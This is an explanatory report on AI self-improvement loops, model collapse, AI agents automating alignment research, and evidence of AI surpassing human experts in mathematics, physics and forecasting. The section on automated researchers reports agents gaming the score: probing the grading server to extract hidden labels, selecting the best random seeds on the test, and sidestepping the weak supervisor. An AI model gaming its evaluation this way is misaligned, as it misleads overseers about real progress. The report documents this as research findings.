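| Ratio r | Gain after 5 rounds | Gain after 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 200 | No limit |
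| 1.1 | 61.1 | 572.7 | No limit |

A few good early rounds are weak evidence about where a loop will end, because after five rounds a loop that will stop improving at 100 points looks much like one that will never stop. In real loops, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous one also changes, depending mostly on whether each round brings in something the model did not already have.

### Concentrating on answers the model already favours

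Some training loops bring in no outside information. The model writes answers, picks the ones it rates highest, and trains on them. By the data processing inequality, this cannot add information about the world, but it can still raise the model's score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They call the process sharpening because training concentrates the model's probability on answers it already rated highly.

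A model can miss its most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, four continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 15%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Picking the more likely token at each step leads to A and misses the most likely answer. In the worst case, finding that answer is computationally intractable, but the model can easily compute the probability of any answer it has already written.

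Huang and colleagues tested this on seven models and six kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. For each question they sampled up to 50 answers and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling in every pairing of model and task. The gains usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples. In some cases more samples made the results worse, either because the model was too weak to rate its own answers or because the most likely answers were too short to include any reasoning.

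The team then fine-tuned two models on their own most likely answers. A small Phi model's accuracy rose by about 19%, in relative terms, on hard mathematics problems, but by only about 2% on school arithmetic problems. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

A made-up test shows where sharpening ends. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, with a 60% chance of being right on 70 of them and a 40% chance on the other 30. Its expected score is 54. Each round of training sharpens the model by squaring the probabilities of the two answers and rescaling them to add up to 1. Over four rounds, the expected score rises to 57.7, 63.4, 68.5 and 69.9. Further rounds bring it closer to 70 but never past it. At that limit, the model always gives the answer it originally favoured, which is wrong on 30 questions. The second round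 raised the score more than the first, even though the score was already close to its limit.

### Training on one's own votes

A model can also use a majority vote to choose its training examples. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each problem several times, and every attempt that matches the most common answer earns a reward, so nobody has to know the correct answer. *RoiRL* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Vasile, 2025) presents a version that takes less compute, in which the model alternates between writing ten attempts at each problem and training on the attempts that agree with the majority. The majority answer can change as the model trains, so later rounds can have different targets.

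They trained three small models on 400 unlabelled mathematics problems and tested them on 100 others. The table gives the percentage correct for the simplest version of the method.

| | Qwen 1.5B | Phi 4B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one answer | 23.9 | 16.0 | 29.5 |
| Before training, vote of 128 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| After training, one answer | 58.7 | 51.1 | 37.6 |
| After training, vote of 10 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |

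The trained models' single answers improved a great deal, but none matched the untrained model's majority vote over 128 answers. Most of the gain therefore let the models use an ability they already had with less computation. With a vote of ten, the trained Qwen and Llama models came within one problem of the earlier vote of 128. The Phi model beat it by 12 points, which supports the team's argument that the method does more than copy a vote. Practice on problems where the majority was right may have improved the model's work on others.

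When the majority answer is wrong, the method trains the model to repeat the mistake. It also reduces the variety in the model's answers, which it depends on. Once all ten attempts at a problem agree, the vote can no longer distinguish better attempts from worse ones, and a correct answer that used to turn up occasionally may have disappeared.

### Model collapse

A loop can also make a model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model learns from text written by the previous one, without anyone selecting the good examples. They found a process they called model collapse, in which rare cases vanish first. Later, the models' output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

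Chance alone can erase rare information. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If that happens, neither the successor nor any model after it can learn about the disease. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in a simple version of this process, where each model copies its data perfectly, all variety eventually disappears. Real models also add errors, because they cannot represent the data exactly and training is imperfect.

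To test this on language, the team fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a replacement data set of the same size to train the next model, and so on for nine generations. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles brought perplexity down from 115 to 34. Over the following generations, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

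Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not usually throw away their old data. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous data, but later models did as well as the first or better when the team added the new stories to everything that had come before. Without the original data, models trained on a growing set of only the latest model's stories still got worse, though more slowly.

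They also worked out the error exactly for a simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship. If c is the error of the first model, the error after n rounds is

- with replacement: c × n
- with accumulation: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c

Each round adds random error. If each round's data replaces the earlier data, all of that error carries over to the next model, and every round adds the same squared error, c. If the data accumulates instead, the data from round i is only 1/i of the total, so it adds only c/i². After ten rounds, the squared error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation.

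This is good evidence that synthetic data on the web need not ruin future models, but in this formula the first model is still the best one. Some of the experiments were less reassuring. A model that generated pictures of faces kept getting slowly worse even when its data accumulated, and it stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a large accumulation of synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. Adding new real data in every round is a stronger remedy, according to earlier work reviewed in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

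Developers normally keep the good outputs and discard the rest, but neither side tested this. The stories that Gerstgrasser's team used as "real" data are an example. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, and they worked well as training data for much smaller models.

### What keeps a loop going

Selection helps most when it uses information that the model lacks. In the test with 100 yes-or-no questions, sharpening stopped at 70 because the model favoured the wrong answer on the other 30, though it still answered those correctly 40% of the time. A checker that kept only correct attempts would push the score towards 100.

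Huang and colleagues found that such a checker could help a lot. On most questions, their models almost always produced at least one correct answer in 50 attempts, far more often than they picked one out using their own ratings. Some of those successes were lucky guesses, because several of the tests were multiple choice or true-or-false.

An experiment can check an answer when no program can. If a model proposes 100 new materials and a laboratory measures their strength, the results contain information that was in neither the model nor its training data. The loop can then run only as fast as the laboratory can test materials. In self-play, the new information comes from games against an improving opponent.

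More computation can also keep a loop going without new data, as search did for AlphaGo Zero. Similarly, a language model can reason at length and then learn to reach the same answers more quickly. The cost of computation may still end the loop. If each gain of 10 points takes ten times as much computation as the last, the fourth round takes 1,000 times as much as the first. The ratio of each gain to the previous one is still 1, but progress per dollar falls sharply.

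Any of these inputs can run out. For example, a checker needs a supply of problems of the right difficulty, although models can write some of them. Errors in the checker also matter more over many rounds, because each model learns to exploit the errors its predecessor found.

### Automating the researchers

In all these loops, people designed the training method. A better method could increase the gains in every later round, so a model that improves the method might have more effect than one that only supplies training examples.

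Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) gave this kind of work to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asking them to improve weak-to-strong generalization. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

Each copy of Claude worked as an agent in its own isolated computing environment, where it could come up with ideas, write code, train models and analyse the results. The agents shared findings on a forum and could use one another's code. They had no access to the correct labels, so they sent their students' predictions to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (a score of 1 would mean that the student did as well as one trained on correct labels).

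| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Two of the researchers | Nine copies of Claude |
| Time | 7 days | 5 days (800 agent-hours in total) |
| Best gap recovered | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The difference in results is very large, but the comparison favours the agents. The two researchers tuned four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could start from the researchers' versions. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test.

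Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One method, which recovered 0.75 of the gap, used the student's internal representations to compare examples. It favoured labels that matched those of similar examples, on the assumption that a label that differs from all of them is probably wrong. It then trained the student on the best half of the labelled examples. Wen and colleagues could follow the agents' methods, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have.

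People still influenced the search. Agents improved faster and ended with a higher score when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without these directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, the same loss of variety that affects a model trained on its own answers. But agents that had to follow a fixed research procedure did worse than agents that could plan their own work.

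The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so they could ignore the supervisor.
- On a set of programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model, and which models were usually right.
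- They trained many students that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next.
- They changed the answer to one question at a time and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. They used this to extract the labels for the five questions they were least sure about.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. The team used the chatbot data for the main experiment because it was the hardest to game.

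They then tested the methods on other tasks. The best one worked in both mathematics and programming. A second worked in mathematics but failed in programming, where the student's first guesses were much worse. The team also tried a third method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not draw out enough of the larger model's knowledge, but also note that the agents tend to exploit features of particular data sets and models.

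The experiment shows that agents can do a well-defined piece of AI research cheaply when a number measures success. It covers only one step of a loop, because the agents improved small Qwen models rather than their own successor. Someone also had to choose a problem with a trustworthy score, and the researchers now consider that choice the main bottleneck.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

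The developers of leading models are closer to a complete loop, since their models help to build the next ones. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) breaks this loop into three stages: a more capable model does more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. The ratio from the start of this section depends on all three stages.

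Suppose a 10% improvement in a model gives a company 30% more research labour. Experiments also need chips, so the extra labour might increase effective research by only 15%, which might improve the next model by 6%. The ratio of the second improvement to the first is 0.6. If that ratio holds, the gains shrink toward zero over successive rounds unless something else, such as more chips, sustains them.

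The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had extensive access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its November report. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Davidson thinks this rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but leaves open the possibility that such a shortage could appear later.

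Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

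A writer known as nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's acceleration may reflect the same change a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

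In October, Google DeepMind's safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the company's progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

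In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reports that agents now control part of the lab's computing power and run experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab has not disclosed the share. Kavukcuoglu also said that full self-improvement was still far away.

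Both accounts can be true, because AI can do a lot of the work without speeding up the whole project by much. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before. The October report is better evidence about speed, because it measured the rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for AI's contribution.

OpenAI's data shows the sharpest change. In November the company published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity and measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

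AI may have contributed to this, but we can't tell how much from the loss figures alone. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI was catching up after struggling for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, people did most of the work, and its results happened to arrive together.

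A lower loss also does not translate directly into greater ability. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about what loss leaves out. Two broad capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR has suggested, as a possible explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

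A single change, such as the arrival of reasoning training or the end of a backlog, would raise the rate of progress once. If instead better models are speeding up the research that produces their successors, the rate should keep rising, at least until chips or experiments become the bottleneck. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. nostalgebraist sees a single jump at each company, followed by roughly steady progress, but Anthropic's jump is only about a year old and there is little data since then.

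## Where machines have passed their trainers, and how it is measured

If a machine's expert trainers write the answer key for a test, the test can show the machine catching up with them but not passing them, because the machine loses marks wherever it is right and they are wrong. Suppose the trainers are right on 90 of 100 questions. A machine that answers every question correctly scores 90, while one that gives the same answers as the trainers, including their mistakes, scores 100.

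Researchers have four main ways to tell whether a machine has passed its trainers. A proof settles a mathematical question, whatever experts believed beforehand. Forecasts can be checked against what happened, such as whether a storm reached the coast. A head-to-head contest needs only a rule for deciding who won. If none of these is available, experts can re-examine the questions where the machine disagrees with the answer key and work out which is right.

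However, re-examining only the questions where the machine and the answer key disagree can raise the machine's score but never lower it. Suppose a machine matches the key on 80 of 100 questions, and experts find that it was also right on 12 of the other 20. Its score rises to 92. But if the machine and the key share a mistake on 5 of the 80 questions where they agreed, the true score is 87. A fair audit therefore also samples the questions where they agreed.

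It is also hard to say who the trainers are. A language model learns from millions of writers, and nobody can test them all, so most studies compare the model with leading experts.

### When the model was right and the key was wrong

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to audit six widely used physics tests. On the three that draw on existing exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and judged the model to be at fault in only four. In the others, the question or the answer key was faulty, or the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

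After physicists audited the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote for the test, the model's score on them rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions, and the physicists audited only questions that the model had apparently failed on every attempt, so mistakes the model shared with the answer key could remain. But the score also rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory where the audit was not limited in this way and kept 49 of the 50 questions.

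Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 new problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem involves extending an existing result with known techniques, and would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were unpublished numbers that were hard to guess. With web access and code execution, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web access it solved 46, which suggests it had memorised much of the research literature.

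At first the model seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the team went back to them, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's.

A specialist had solved each of the 50 problems before submitting it, so the original key recorded the specialists' own answers. That key was wrong on several problems, while the model missed one. By this count, the model reached Cunningham's super-strong grade, because it outscored a group in which the right specialist answered each question.

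The margin is small and comes from a single run. Some of the specialists had used AI tools, and any mistake shared by the model and the answer key would have gone unnoticed. The one problem the model missed was also a little unfair, because it asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the person who set it had started from the equation.

OpenAI has not published what taught the model physics, so the result can't show whether papers, human graders or checkable answers mattered most.

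### Mathematics

Proofs avoid the problem of the key altogether. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. It concerns the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. Erdős found an arrangement with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

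pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model proved that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture, so on a true-or-false test they would have marked the correct answer, "false", as wrong. Scientific American reports that they had put more effort into proving the conjecture than disproving it, and that even those who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to pursue such a long and difficult construction without some hint that it would succeed.

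Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a shorter version. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace the argument's crucial ideas to existing work in number theory. The model had applied these ideas to a problem in another field, much as we would expect from Cunningham's interpolation mechanism. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, but gives no details of its training.

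A counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture was even easier to check. The conjecture concerns maps that move points using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If that determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture held that the map must also be reversible as a whole.

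In July Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions for which this is false. With u = 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so you can't tell from the result which of the three points it started from. A patient reader can check this by hand.

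Finding the map was much harder. In the What's new blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao notes that more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant must all cancel, so a brute-force search is very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

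No one could check the Riemann hypothesis by hand. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after four checks:

1. The formal statement matches the hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
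2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The number of checkers matters because AI agents are good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's own. According to De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote one of the newer checkers and a proof of its consistency, under heavy human supervision. A checker written by Claude does not give fully independent evidence for a proof found with Claude. But Lean's official checker verified the consistency proof, and third-party checkers also accepted the proof of the hypothesis.

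Claude worked with a mathematician, Alpöge, on the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, although it improved a related result while trying. No mathematician had managed to prove the hypothesis before, and it is hard to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude.

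OpenAI's October results needed much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt, while Alpöge worked with Claude for months. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on.

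According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), none of the three came with Lean code, though about 45% of the manuscripts did. When there is code, someone still has to compare it with the paper. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts about 38 of 290 results whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything.

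The true error rate was unknown as of mid-November because nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the Lean code. Three withdrawals out of 722 would be an error rate of 0.4% if someone had checked the other 719 just as carefully.

A proof also can't show where its ideas came from. In September OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds, and Lean certified the proof. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. The proof is correct either way, but the model's lead over people would be smaller if people had supplied the method.

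Open problems also favour the machine as a test. Nobody has solved them, so a model that proves one correctly beats every human on that question. A test made up of theorems that people have proved and models can't would favour people instead. These successes show that models can produce mathematics that no person had managed, but they don't show how models and mathematicians compare across the whole subject.

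### Hurricanes, persuasion and mammograms

Outside mathematics, the best substitute for a proof is to check a prediction against what later happens. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on a reconstruction of past global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. The model learned from measurements of the weather rather than from people's forecasts, so it did not have to copy forecasters' misjudgements. It may still have inherited some errors from the reconstruction, because a physics-based model fills the gaps between measurements.

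According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

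The comparison covers only part of one season. The center has also used AI models since 2025, so its forecasters had access to the machine they were compared with. If anything, this makes the model's lead more impressive, because the forecasters could have matched it by copying its forecasts.

Persuasion can be measured by its results, even though it has no correct answer. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These are average leads over groups of experts, so they do not establish that the AI would beat the best of them.

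Developers have not published enough about their training to show how leading models became so persuasive. Imitating persuasive writing and training on people's preferences may each have contributed. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), showed that training a model specifically to persuade can make it more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate.

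In breast cancer screening, it may take years to learn whether a radiologist or an AI read a scan correctly. If the radiologist misses a tumour and records the scan as normal, an AI that spotted the tumour would seem to have raised a false alarm. The mistake becomes clear only when a doctor later diagnoses the cancer.

A Swedish trial followed about 106,000 women between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in The Lancet that radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

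The software, Transpara, learned from confirmed diagnoses and not just from radiologists' opinions. Its maker's filing with the US regulator describes training on biopsy-proven cancers and benign lesions, and on normal tissue. It could therefore learn signs that radiologists overlook. Radiologists still influenced the data, because they decide which women need a biopsy. The trial tested radiologists working with the software, so it can't show that the software alone is better than they are.

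### Where experts still do better

Theoretical physics shows that a model can outperform people at one part of a job and still be far from outperforming them at the whole job. Physicists have to choose a question, turn it into a calculation, then do the calculation. Chandra and colleagues tested models only on the last step. In their experience, models asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting question when the original proves too hard. They had seen no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an AI working on its own. They say that they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

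A calculation can reach the correct number through a flawed argument. *PHYRD* (2026) tests models on 63 problems that involve deriving published results and 43 that change the theory's assumptions. The models' remaining failures included faulty algebra, missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory. A test that grades only final answers, as TheoPhysEval does, could miss some of these failures.

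Experimental work seems to be harder for models. When a team at Peking University asked AI agents to reproduce the numerical results of experimental physics papers, none reproduced a paper in full. The agents could answer questions about the methods, but small errors in data analysis and simulation made their final numbers wrong.

In much other expert work, there is no agreed way to tell who is better. Clinicians often disagree about which of two answers is safer, so a model that judged safety better than all of them would be hard to recognise. Patients' later health could settle some of these cases. It is less clear what could settle whether one novel is better than another, or whether a physicist has chosen the right question.

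### How much less data children need

People also still learn far more than models do from a small amount of language. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on limited text, uses 100 million words as a rough estimate of what a child has encountered by age 13. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because children can see and touch what people are talking about, and they can ask questions. Evolution may also have given them useful assumptions about the world, while a model starts from random weights. But these advantages don't help a developer who has only a few examples of a task.

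A machine can surpass people even if it learns less from each example than they do, as long as it gets enough examples. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself. The same approach would not work for a disease with 50 known patients, or for an experiment that takes a year.

### Does the lead depend on an independent check?

The table compares the fields using Cunningham's grades, with leading experts standing in for the trainers. A check is independent if it doesn't rely on the trainers' opinion of the answer.

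| Field | What supervised the model | Independent check | Grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Rules, search and self-play | Result of the game | Strong, but not super-strong, because people see some dangers that programs miss |
| Open problems in mathematics | Unpublished for the 2026 models | Proof | Super-strong on the problems solved |
| Calculations in theoretical physics | Unpublished | Partial: specialists reworked disputed answers | Super-strong, narrowly, on one set of 50 |
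| Hurricane paths | Past weather and storm records | Where the storm went | Strong, in part of one season |
| Persuasion | Unpublished | Changes in opinion, donations | At least weak, compared with professionals |
| Mammography | Biopsy results and normal scans | Later diagnoses | Untested for the software alone |
| Choosing research questions | Unpublished | None agreed | None shown |

Machines most clearly lead in fields where results can be checked independently, partly because nobody could tell that a machine was ahead without such a check. A model might already choose better research questions than physicists do, but that lead would not appear in the table.

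Experiments that use the same test but change the supervision avoid this problem. DeepMind used game results to compare Go programs, and the one that learned from self-play overtook one trained on human moves. In mathematics, Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained on correct answers did better than one trained on another model's judgements. So an independent check can help a model surpass its trainer as well as show that it has, although in mathematics the model trained on judgements also surpassed its judge.

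A check is not enough by itself, though. A program can compare an agent's numbers with those in an experimental paper, but the agents at Peking University still failed. They had to get a long series of steps right, and a model learns little from a check on the final number if it almost never gets that far.
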